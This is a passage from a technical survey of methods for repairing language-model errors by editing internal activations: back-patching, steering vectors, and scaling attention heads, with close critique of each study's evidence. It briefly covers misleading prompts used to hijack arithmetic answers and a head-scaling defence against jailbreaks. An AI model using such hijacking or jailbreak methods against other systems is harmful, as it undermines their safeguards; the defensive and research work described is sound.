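$$B=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W_Q)(h_{\text{high}}W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right)h_{\text{high}}W_V W_O,$$

where $h_{\text{low}}$ contains the activations at the chosen low layer and $h_{\text{high}}$ those at all positions in the layers above it. The softmax turns the match between them into weights that sum to 1, and $d'$ is the width of the new block. The model adds $B$ to the residual stream at the low layer and runs forward again. Training sets the four matrices $W$.

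Unlike back-patching, the method can move information between positions, adds to the stream without overwriting it, and can use a different source for each prompt. On the Mozart query, the trained block mostly took activations from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and added them to layer 6 at the last word, as the diagnosis would suggest.

Yu and colleagues added the block at layer 6 of four models. Accuracy on Biran and colleagues' two-step queries rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy also rose on four other sets of arithmetic and reasoning questions. On one of them, a set of arithmetic word problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 21.1% to 88.9%.

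These accuracies come from one fixed method, so they are stronger evidence of a usable repair than the any-pair scores for back-patching. But Yu and colleagues trained the new block on each task and compared the result with the original model, which had no such training, so some of the gain could come from training on the task or its answer format. Isolating the value of the backward connection would require training an equally small addition that can't read from later layers.

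Another experiment partly fills this gap. Llama 7B scored 67.1% on sums of three numbers unaided and 93.2% with back attention at layer 6. The gain shrank steadily as the block was placed higher. Training was the same each time, but a higher block has fewer later layers to read from and fewer layers left to use what it reads. We would expect this decline if the connection matters, although other trained additions might also work better in low layers.

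They also trained very small transformers from scratch on two-digit addition. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, and a two-layer model reached 92.5%. A one-layer model with back attention reached 93.8% with 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters. Back attention runs the single layer twice, so it can replace a second layer on this task.

### Does the first fact really come first?

Both repairs assume that a model resolves the intermediate name and then uses it to find the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models generally answer such queries this way. They took two-, three- and four-step queries that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly and recorded the layer at which each name first became readable.

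In Llama 3, the final answer was often readable at the query's last word in an earlier layer than the first intermediate name was at the query's subject. This happened in 37.2% of two-step queries, 46.0% of three-step queries and 69.8% of four-step queries. Liu and colleagues call it layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions, and that attention in later layers selects among them. If so, a model can fail because it recalls the answer too weakly or because it doesn't select it.

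Reinterpreting existing results, Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works because it strengthens early recall of the final answer. It need not deliver the intermediate name to the layer that needed it. An experiment that removed the name "John Lennon" from the copied activation and then checked whether back-patching still worked could help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for inversion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. On average, the final answer appeared before the first intermediate name only for four-step queries in Llama 3 (layer 4.2 compared with 5.6). In GPT-J, the average order was as expected for queries of every length. Names decoded from early layers are also noisy, and Liu and colleagues warn that common names can appear by coincidence. When they kept only the 10% of decoded texts most similar to the queries, the difference in Llama 3 nearly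 vanished (5.8 compared with 5.9).

Another limitation of the decoding method, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, is that the layers that process the inserted activation can add information. If an answer is readable at layer 4, the rest of the model can derive it from that activation, but the activation may not already contain it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether early activations at the last words affect the answer, by replacing them with activations from a run with a corrupted subject. In GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than the same change at the subject did, but in Llama 3 it had much less effect than the change at the subject. So early recall at the last words seems to matter less in Llama 3, where the early answer was easier to see.

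Repairing such failures doesn't require settling this dispute, since the remedy under both accounts is to send late activations to early layers. But the dispute makes the layer at which a name becomes readable a poor guide to which queries back-patching will fix.

### Image states that align with text too late

In models that accept images, Nikankin and colleagues traced the performance gap between pictures and text to how the model processes the picture. This suggests repairing the gap by making the picture's activations resemble those of the equivalent text before the rest of the model uses them.

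To see how this resemblance develops across layers, they matched the activation at each image position with the most similar activation from the equivalent text, then averaged the similarities at each layer. The average rose with depth, but much of the increase came after information from the image had already passed to later positions. They therefore copied the image activations from later layers back to earlier ones, at all image positions at once and over a window of one, three or five layers.

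Across five tasks and three models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B), accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on recalling facts about pictured people and landmarks to 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene. The average gain over the other 14 combinations of model and task, leaving out Pixtral's 17.8 points, was about 3.7 points. Pixtral had no gap to close on counting objects or on naming the colour of an object in a row, because it already did better on these tasks with pictures than with text.

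This test is stricter than the one for two-step queries. For each model and task, Nikankin and colleagues used one setting for all pictures:

$$\max_{t<s}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_n(s,t).$$

The maximum is now outside the sum, so right answers that the copy made wrong count against it. But they chose the setting with the best result and reported that result. They describe separate discovery and evaluation prompts for finding circuits, but not for choosing the layers. They say they searched copies from the upper half of the layers to the lower half, but Qwen's best settings include a copy from layer 11 to layer 7 in a 28-layer model, so the actual search must have been wider.

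Choosing the best of several hundred settings will produce small gains by chance. Qwen's 2.1-point gain on judging mood is about five pictures out of 245. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on the same task is about 44 pictures, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Results on a standard set of questions about photographs are more convincing, because each model answered 3,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma. The researchers seem to have used these questions to pick the best setting too, so the gains are probably still somewhat too high, but picking the best setting should inflate them less with this many questions.

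Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help regardless of what the activations contain. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues did the same back-patching on the text prompts, whose activations are textual from the start. The text prompts gained less than the pictures in about 79% of the comparisons. The exceptions were mainly in factual recall, where text gained more for over half of the layer pairs in Qwen and Gemma.

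The control supports their explanation, but the models had less room to improve on text. Qwen and Gemma, for instance, already scored about 99% on written arithmetic, compared with 67.6% and 87.5% on pictures of the same sums. Even if extra computation were all that mattered, accuracy would often have risen more on the pictures.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the copy up to ten times with the best settings. Copies beyond the first lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, and accuracy fell further with each repetition. They attribute this to the activations becoming less and less like those the receiving layers processed in training.

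### Copying from a run that succeeded

Back-patching can only move an activation that the failing run has computed. If that run never forms a useful activation, another run may be able to supply one.

Tai (2026), in *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking*, tested this on arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B could solve. Tai placed misleading text before each problem, which was either worked examples with wrong answers, a distracting riddle, or a confident but false claim about the answer. Tai then used only the problems that the model got wrong. To correct these errors, Tai recorded the residual stream at one layer while the model answered the plain problem, then copied that activation into the misled run as it generated its first token.

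With the riddle, copying restored 47 of 100 answers at layer 26 in Qwen and 39 of 100 at layer 14 in Llama. Tai then tested the same Qwen layer on a different set of mathematics problems, where copying restored 13 of 50 answers. Copying worked poorly against false claims, restoring at best 20% of answers in Qwen and 10% in Llama. The best single layer also varied with the random seed (18, 20 or 26 in Qwen), although a broader band of layers worked fairly consistently.

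It would be natural to conclude that the copied activation carries the undisturbed reasoning into the misled run. Tai checked this by copying other things in its place:

| What replaced the activation | Llama, wrong examples (30 problems) | Llama, riddle (60 problems) | Qwen, riddle (31 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the plain version of the problem | 63% | 38% | 61% |
| Random noise of similar size | 23% | 47% | 39% |
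| Zeros | 37% | 33% | 16% |
| Plain version, from a layer half as deep | 10% | 57% | – |
| Activation from one unrelated problem | – | – | 55% |

Only the results for wrong examples clearly support the idea that the content of the copied activation matters. When a riddle had misled Llama, random noise did at least as well as the activation from the plain version. The copy may have worked just by disrupting the riddle's influence, which let the model solve the problem from the text still in its prompt. In Qwen, an activation from one unrelated problem did almost as well as the matching one, so what the activation supplied was not specific to the problem.

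A separate check in Qwen raises doubts about how reliable the effect is. With the same layer and the same kind of riddle, the copy restored only 1 of 20 answers. That result would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were near 47%, so the two samples must have differed in some important way. The corresponding check in Llama restored 9 of 20, in line with the main result.

Tai also applied the repair to problems without misleading text, and it broke none of 20 right answers in either model. This was expected, because in a plain prompt the repair replaces an activation with itself. Inserting the activation from an unrelated problem is a better test. That broke 3 of 20 right answers in Qwen and none in Llama, while random noise broke 7 of 20 in each.

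Using the matching activation is also hard to justify in practice, because anyone who can run the plain version of the problem already has the model's answer and doesn't need to repair the misled run. The unrelated donor avoids this difficulty because its activation could be recorded in advance. But having the model rephrase the prompt before answering did nearly as well as the matching activation, restoring 50% of answers compared with 60% on 30 problems in Qwen, and 33% compared with 40% on 30 problems in Llama.

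*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) corrects a well-known mistake by copying a smaller part of a model's internal state. When asked in a question-and-answer format whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose 9.11, but it answered correctly when asked in a simpler format. Sandoval copied the output of the attention block in layer 10 from the simpler format to the question-and-answer format, and the model gave the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction produced the mistake in the simpler format.

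Replacing the whole residual stream produced gibberish, while replacing only the attention output in layer 9 or 11 didn't fix the answer. Sandoval takes the gibberish as a sign that the model's representations of the two formats are incompatible. The copying procedure may also have contributed. It matched the two prompts by position number even though they differ in length, so it probably copied some activations to the wrong words.

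Sandoval reports success in 1,000 of 1,000 runs, but all of them used the same prompt with randomness turned off, so they amount to one success. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the mistake in the failing format. The transplant repaired one of these (9.8 and 9.11) but not the other (10.9 and 10.11), yet the paper counts four of the five pairs as successes. An appendix also gives the question-and-answer wording as its example of the format that works.

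The paper's boldest claim is that any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads are enough for the repair, while seven are too few and odd-numbered heads never help. This contradicts its introduction, which states that the repair needs all 32 heads. An odd-even split would be surprising in any case, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbers are mostly labels. Accepting the claim would require seeing the same split on other questions and with other groupings of 16 heads.

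## Adding a vector that engages a reliable pathway

An activation copied from a single prompt carries details specific to that prompt, and averaging activations over many prompts removes most of them. If the prompts all call for the same step, adding the average vector to the model's activations on a new prompt can trigger the mechanism the model already has for that step, so the model performs it on the new material.

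### Task vectors and function vectors

This approach grew out of research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can continue with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single activation can replace the examples. They ran a model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →", and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. They called this activation a task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector, which contained nothing about corn because the first prompt didn't mention it.

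Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the patch kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Without the examples or the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. All the tasks had one-token answers, so the result may not extend to longer answers.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples in the prompt conflict with the patched activation. They gave the model examples of finding the next letter of the alphabet and patched in an activation from a task of capitalising letters. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. Quirke's averaged vector, by contrast, failed when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite task. The results may differ because Hendel and colleagues overwrote the activation at the arrow, while Quirke added to an activation and left its original content in place.

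Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector that can be added. They first averaged each attention head's output over prompts with good examples of a task $t$. They then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest rise across all tasks form a small set $\mathcal A$, which in GPT-J contains 10 of 448 heads. The function vector is the sum of their averages:

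$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}.$$

The researchers added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and tested it on six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
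| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. The choice of heads also matters. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream, accuracy on the query alone rose only to 9.5%.

Todd and colleagues found that a vector's effect fell sharply when it was added in late layers. If the vector only boosted likely answer words directly, such as the names of capitals, it should work well just before the output. The drop therefore suggests that the vector relies on the layers in between to carry out the task. Vectors also worked in formats very different from the original. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of opposites in GPT-J's continuations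 from 0.3% to 67.7%. The share reached 52.7% even after a phrase that called for a synonym.

How a vector triggers later computation is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies how vectors that make a model refuse requests affect later computation. Holding every attention weight fixed while adding the vector reduced the vector's performance by only 8.83%. The vector therefore mostly changed what the attention heads copied and had little effect on which positions they read.

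### Where factual recall fails in other languages

Lu and colleagues used averaged vectors to repair a failure that occurs in ordinary use. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in each of six languages. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument. The model correctly completed 508 of the 2,385 non-English prompts (21.3%).

Lu and colleagues looked for where the others failed by applying the logit lens at layer 21 and checking whether the right English answer ranked first.

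| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right English answer ranked first at layer 21 | 385 (16.1%) | 407 (17.1%) |
| Right English answer not ranked first | 123 (5.2%) | 1,470 (61.6%) |

In 407 cases, 21.7% of the errors, the model had the English answer and failed to convert it. This puts a ceiling on any repair that improves only the conversion. Errors made up 78.7% of all prompts, so the most it could gain is

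$$0.787\times0.217\approx0.171,$$

or about 17 percentage points. Accuracy would rise from 21.3% to about 38%, and the other 62% of prompts would still fail.

The ceiling depends on the layer at which one looks for the English answer. It would be 9.4 points at layer 20, between 18 and 19.4 at layers 22 to 25, and 40.1 at layer 26. Some of the jump at layer 26 may be spurious, because Lu and colleagues counted a token as right if it appeared anywhere within the English answer. A short fragment could pass, as could a French or Spanish word with the same spelling. The table also shows that the English answer isn't always a necessary step, since it did not rank first at layer 21 in nearly a quarter of the correct completions (123 of 508).

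The model scored 56.1% on direct translation. Direct translation and recall both rely mainly on the MLP blocks in layers 22 to 27, but they activate the neurons there in different patterns. The cosine similarity between the activations on the two tasks averaged only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

The larger group of errors arises earlier. On English prompts, information about the relation (for example, "religion") moves to the last position before the answer appears there. At layer 16, the relation word ranked first at that position on 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts. Lu and colleagues removed the five heads most important for recalling each relation in English. This damaged the model's answers to non-English prompts it had completed correctly, but had almost no effect on those it had failed, so the model was apparently not using those heads on the failed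 prompts.

### A translation vector and a recall vector

For the conversion errors, Lu and colleagues built a vector from the difference between two tasks. Let $\mathcal T$ be a set of prompts that ask for a translation, such as "Please translate this word into Spanish. Word: mammal, Translation:", and let $\mathcal C$ be the recall prompts. With $h_p^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at the last token of prompt $p$ in layer $\ell$, the translation vector is

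$$\Delta^{\ell}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal T}h_p^{\ell}-\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal C}h_p^{\ell}.$$

The vector was added at the last token of a recall prompt, and layer 21 worked best on validation prompts. Because the vector is computed from averages over all languages and relations, it can't specify which language to answer in, so the model has to take that from the prompt. Using a separate vector for each language worked about as well.

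The vector raised the conversion rate, the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers, from 39.56% to 67.74%. These figures weight the five languages equally, and almost half of the gain comes from Chinese, where the rate rose from 0% to 67%. When all the prompts are pooled, the rate rises from 49% to about 69%. The repaired rate is higher than the 56.1% for direct translation, probably because facts that the model can recall tend to involve more common words.

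Besides requiring a different step, translation prompts differ from recall prompts in that they contain an instruction and end in a label that should be followed immediately by a single word. The vector may therefore also make the model more likely to answer immediately in one word, which alone would improve its results on a test that scores the next token.

For recall itself, Lu and colleagues used an average without subtracting anything. They put five worked examples before each training prompt, averaged the residual stream at the last token of layer 3, and added the average at twice its strength:

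$$h'=h^{3}+2\,\bar h^{3}_{\text{examples}}.$$

A function vector specifies one task, such as giving a capital. This vector mixes ten relations and six languages, so it can't specify which fact to retrieve. Lu and colleagues interpret it as a general signal to recall something. Adding it brought relation words to the last position even more often than real examples did. With the vector added, removing the English recall heads also reduced performance on prompts where the model had not used them before. This is direct evidence that the vector engaged the intended mechanism.

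The results for one test split show what each vector contributed:

| Language | Unrepaired | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| All five | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
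| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The combined repair applies the translation vector at layer 25 instead of layer 21 and doubles its strength. Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 points, and a gain of 37.6 points for the lowest-scoring language. The gains in the table are slightly larger, probably because the headline figures average over several random splits.

On this split, the model left English answers unconverted on about 14.8% of the prompts, so converting them all would have gained about 14.8 points. The translation vector gained 11.4 points, but some of that gain came from elsewhere, because the vector also raised the share of prompts with the right English answer from 29.3% to 33.5%.

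The recall vector alone nearly doubled accuracy, and adding the translation vector raised it by less than two more points. The two repairs overlap, since the recall vector also raised the pooled conversion rate from 49% to 61%. French, which started highest, hardly changed.

The recall vector raised English accuracy by almost 11 points, which complicates the explanation. If it only connected other languages to a mechanism that English prompts already use well, it should have done little for English. Part of the vector must therefore help with recall, or with giving short answers, in any language. A vector averaged from prompts without worked examples would show how much of the effect comes from those examples.

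The evidence covers ten relations and five non-English languages, three of them written in non-Latin scripts, in a single model with three billion parameters. Putting five examples in the prompt and fine-tuning the model each gave higher accuracy than adding the vectors.

### Reasoning steps that a base model can perform

The same kind of experiment can help settle what further training adds to a model. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a reasoning model is trained further to write long solutions before it answers. Developers mostly do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, or by distillation, which trains it on solutions written by a stronger model. If adding a vector makes the base model reason almost as well, the further training probably did not have to create the reasoning mechanisms.

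Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model selects the vectors. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 works as follows:

1. Record the reasoning model's activations on sentences from its solutions, and sort them into a small number of groups. One 7-billion-parameter model had 15, with labels such as "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Stepwise Analysis".
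2. Run the base model over the reasoning model's solutions and find the tokens where its own top prediction differs. Train one vector $V_c$ for each group $c$ to make the base model produce the reasoning model's token there. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector at each position $p$, so that $h'_p=h_p+\alpha(h_p,c)\,V_c$.
3. Let the base model solve new problems. The reasoning model processes the growing solution, and its activations determine which group's vector to add.

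The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}.$$

Recovery averaged about 76% for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The hybrids received a vector at only 5–12% of tokens. Recovery averaged 11% for distilled models, or nearer 8.5% without QwQ-32B, whose training combined distillation and reinforcement learning.

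One competition problem was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 on an interval. The hybrid first got 1, rejected this as too low, then tried $a=8$, $b=-8$, $c=1$ and reached the correct answer, 17. The base model alone got it wrong.

Fifteen fixed vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of different problems, so the base model must do much of the calculation itself. This is the main reason to think it already has reasoning mechanisms that it doesn't use. But the reasoning model takes part throughout, so it could be supplying some of the solution. If an answer runs to 1,000 tokens and 12% of them receive one of 15 vectors, the choices of vector could carry up to about 470 bits of information, far more than it takes to state a number. There is no evidence that the hybrids work this way, but their results don't rule out help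 from the reasoning model.

The prompts also tend to widen the gap, because the reasoning models were told to reason step by step while the base model and the hybrid received only the question. Giving the base model the same instruction might have recovered some of what the vectors did.

The first preprint made a similar claim on different evidence. It tested four distilled models and QwQ-32B, none of which was trained only by reinforcement learning, although the preprint at the time described QwQ-32B as trained directly that way. Its headline figure, recovery of up to 91%, was the best of ten results and came from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. On the same benchmark, the four distilled models recovered between 3.5% and 58.2%, with an average of 34%. The highest recovery on grade-school problems, 81.8%, was a gain of 1.8 points out of a gap of only 2.2.

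The method also changed. In the preprint, the system tried each vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model influenced the choice of words as well as the kind of step. In the later version, a trained network sets the strength. This makes it a cleaner test and may be one reason its figure for distilled models is lower.

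The preprint's own controls also weaken the idea, expressed in its title, that reasoning models mainly learn *when* to use each step. For QwQ-32B and its base model, the results on competition mathematics were:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| One general vector, no vectors for particular steps | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector plus step vectors chosen at random | 77.8% |
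| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% |

One general vector accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained, and choosing the right step at the right time accounted for the rest.

In the later study *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one vector for each selected layer to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. They added the same vectors to every token of every problem, so they did not have to choose when to steer, and no second model could pass on information while the first one worked. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the hybrids provide that such training brings out abilities a model already has. However, it addresses a narrower question, because at least two of the five starting models had already learned to reason by distillation.

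Cai and colleagues also found that fixed vectors worked much worse when the model to be imitated had not been trained by reinforcement learning. Their explanation, which may also apply to the hybrids, is that reinforcement learning starts from a model's own attempts, so the trained model's outputs tend to stay close to the original's. With other kinds of training, the differences between the two models may vary from one input to the next, and a fixed vector can't reproduce that variation. Poor recovery for distilled models therefore doesn't prove that the base models lack the mechanisms, because a vector may be too crude to engage them.

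Fixed vectors did poorly near the output, as function vectors had. Cai and colleagues traced this to there being too few layers left to adapt a constant signal to each token. Varying the vector's strength from token to token improved results at all four late layers they tested.

More than one vector can restore the same ability. On a set of science questions, the first trained set of vectors reached 67.5% accuracy, and an eighth set, perpendicular to the previous seven at every layer, still reached 62.0%. So restoring an ability with a vector shows that the ability can be engaged, but not which signal the trained model uses.

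The pattern extends to image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors to six image-generating models recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The paper also tested hard prompts, which the original model had failed with three different random starting points. The original model succeeded on 14.9% of these with a fourth starting point, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of the trained model's improvement.

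### A backtracking vector that needs the trained model

Reasoning models often abandon an approach and try another, which researchers call backtracking. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* that a vector can control backtracking in distilled models. They averaged the activations at backtracking sentences and subtracted the average over all the text. Adding the resulting vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

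Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked whether the base model already has this direction. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solve 300 problems and marked where it backtracked. They then ran both this model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, over these solutions and computed a vector from each model at layer 10, using tokens about 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began. Using earlier tokens makes the vector more likely to capture what leads to backtracking, and not just the word "wait".

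The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one increased backtracking by a comparable amount in the reasoning model but produced no backtracking in the base model.

A vector from the base model can thus trigger a behaviour that the base model doesn't show. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that further training connected this representation to backtracking. The base model had the signal but lacked the mechanism that responds to it, and strengthening the signal can't repair this kind of failure.

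Ward and colleagues measured backtracking imperfectly, by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". When they checked the flagged sentences themselves, about 83% were real cases. Random noise also made "wait" more frequent, though much less than the vector did. The direction is active across much of the reasoning model's text and doesn't reliably indicate when the model will backtrack, so it is probably one of several signals. The study covered only one pair of models.

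This result conflicts less with the hybrid results than it first appears to, because Ward and colleagues used a distilled model, and hybrids recovered little for models of that kind. In the first preprint, a hybrid of the same two models recovered 56.1% of the gap on grade-school problems but only 3.5% on competition mathematics, where backtracking should matter more.

The vectors were also made differently. Ward and colleagues subtracted one average from another, which yields a signal the model already produces. The hybrids' vectors were trained to reproduce a reasoning model's words, and training can find an effective direction that the model never uses by itself. The success of a trained vector is thus weaker evidence that the model already has a switch, and an averaged vector may fail only because averaging missed the switch. Training a backtracking vector in Llama-3.1-8B itself would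 help decide between these readings, if the test checked whether the model actually tried a different approach after writing "wait".

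## Strengthening reliable attention heads and weakening faulty ones

A steering vector adds an outside signal to the model's computation. When a mechanism is already active but other parts of the model outweigh it, one can instead scale up the output of reliable attention heads or remove unreliable ones.

### How weak heads outvote a reliable one

Suppose a line of code needs three closing brackets and the model has to choose between the token for three and the token for two. One reliable head favours three, and six weaker heads slightly favour two. With invented numbers, they add the following to the two logits:

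| | Three brackets (right) | Two brackets (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Each of the six weaker heads | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.5 | −0.3 |

The model chooses two, although its best head clearly favours three. Multiplying the reliable head's output by $\alpha$ changes the difference to

$$1.5\,\alpha - 6\times 0.3 = 1.5\,\alpha - 1.8,$$

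which is positive when $\alpha$ is above 1.2. At $\alpha=1.5$ the totals are 4.2 and 3.75, and the model chooses three. Removing two of the weaker heads also works, with totals of 2.8 and 2.5.

In a real model, later layers also read a head's output, so scaling an early head changes what those layers add. Some heads also help by lowering a wrong token's score. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for the head that did most to stop a model from repeating a name already used in the sentence. In models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters, this head attended to the second mention of the name and lowered that name's score. Ranking heads only by the tokens they promote would miss it.

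### Scaling the heads that close brackets correctly

Rai and colleagues had found a head in CodeLlama-7b that beat the full model at closing brackets. To repair the errors in all seven of their models, they ranked the components and strengthened the best ones:

1. For each head, find how often it scores the right bracket token highest of the four. Count the versions of the task (one, two, three or four brackets) on which it does so at least 70% of the time. Heads that pass on more versions rank higher.
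2. Sort the heads within each group by how selectively they promote the right token. A head promotes a token if that token's score is at least half the head's highest score for any token. Recall $R$ is how often the head promotes the right token when it should, and precision $P$ is how often a token it promotes is right. The two combine into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.
3. Multiply the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen for each model on development examples.

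They scaled the same heads at every position and for every number of brackets, because in practice nobody would know in advance where the code needed brackets or how many.

Scaling ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on every version, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Scaling MLP neurons did little, especially in the smaller models.

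This provides the evidence for outvoting that was missing in the GPT-2 models, where no single head was reliable on all four versions. Pushing the model towards longer closings in every case could have fixed its errors on four brackets, but would have made it less accurate on three. Scaling the same heads got both right, so their output must have depended on how many brackets the code needed. It is still unclear why scaling didn't work in GPT-2 Small, which has as many heads that are accurate on four brackets as GPT-2 Medium, and whose heads are about as selective.

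The heads that matter most to a task are not always the best ones to strengthen. Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. Scaling the top heads on that list worked about as well in models with over a billion parameters, but it failed on four brackets in the three smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads from the patching list to the ten that had given about 100% accuracy lowered accuracy to 4%. These five heads acted at earlier positions and couldn't affect the output directly. Adding ten such heads lowered accuracy to nearly 0%. Rai and colleagues suggest that strengthening heads that do intermediate work makes the model unstable.

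In Pythia-6.9b, each of two non-overlapping sets of four heads gave about 100%. The researchers interpret this as redundancy in the model. Many other sets might have worked too, and scaling random sets could test this.

To check for damage, they ran HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads scaled. CodeLlama went from 30.48% to 29.87%, a loss of one problem. Pythia gained one problem, and Llama 2 7B rose from 11.58% to 17.07%, a gain of nine. With up to 60 heads scaled, CodeLlama and Pythia lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. These results suggest little damage to programming ability, but they don't cover other abilities.

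The gains were much smaller on arithmetic with two numbers, where they scaled 30 heads:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

The largest gain was about 20 points, for Pythia on multiplication. The bracket task has one rule and four possible answers, while sums have hundreds of possible answers. A head that promotes the right answer to one sum may promote a wrong answer to another. GPT-2 XL's zeros on addition and subtraction may mean it has no working mechanism to strengthen. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

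One can also learn the multipliers by training. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, changed the outputs of whole attention and MLP blocks, or the residual stream itself, to

$$h' = (1+\beta\alpha)\,h,$$

where training sets a separate $\alpha$ for each layer and position. The training objective rewards multipliers that make the right token win when $\beta=1$ and the wrong one win when $\beta=-1$. It also penalises changes to the model's predictions and the use of many multipliers. On two simple tasks, this worked about as well as training a steering vector at every location. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, it needs 912 numbers where the vectors need 1,459,200. So on these tasks it was enough to change the strength of signals the model already produces. But since the same multipliers can also make the wrong answer win,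 their success doesn't show that the right one had been outvoted.

Fixed multipliers are also the same for every prompt. Stoehr and colleagues therefore tested a version that computes each multiplier from the activation it scales, which lets the method handle prompts of different lengths. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual heads to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It learns which heads to scale and computes each head's multiplier from the head's query vector, which determines which tokens the head attends to. It scales the heads only while the model processes the prompt, not while it generates a response.

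### Shifting heads towards true answers

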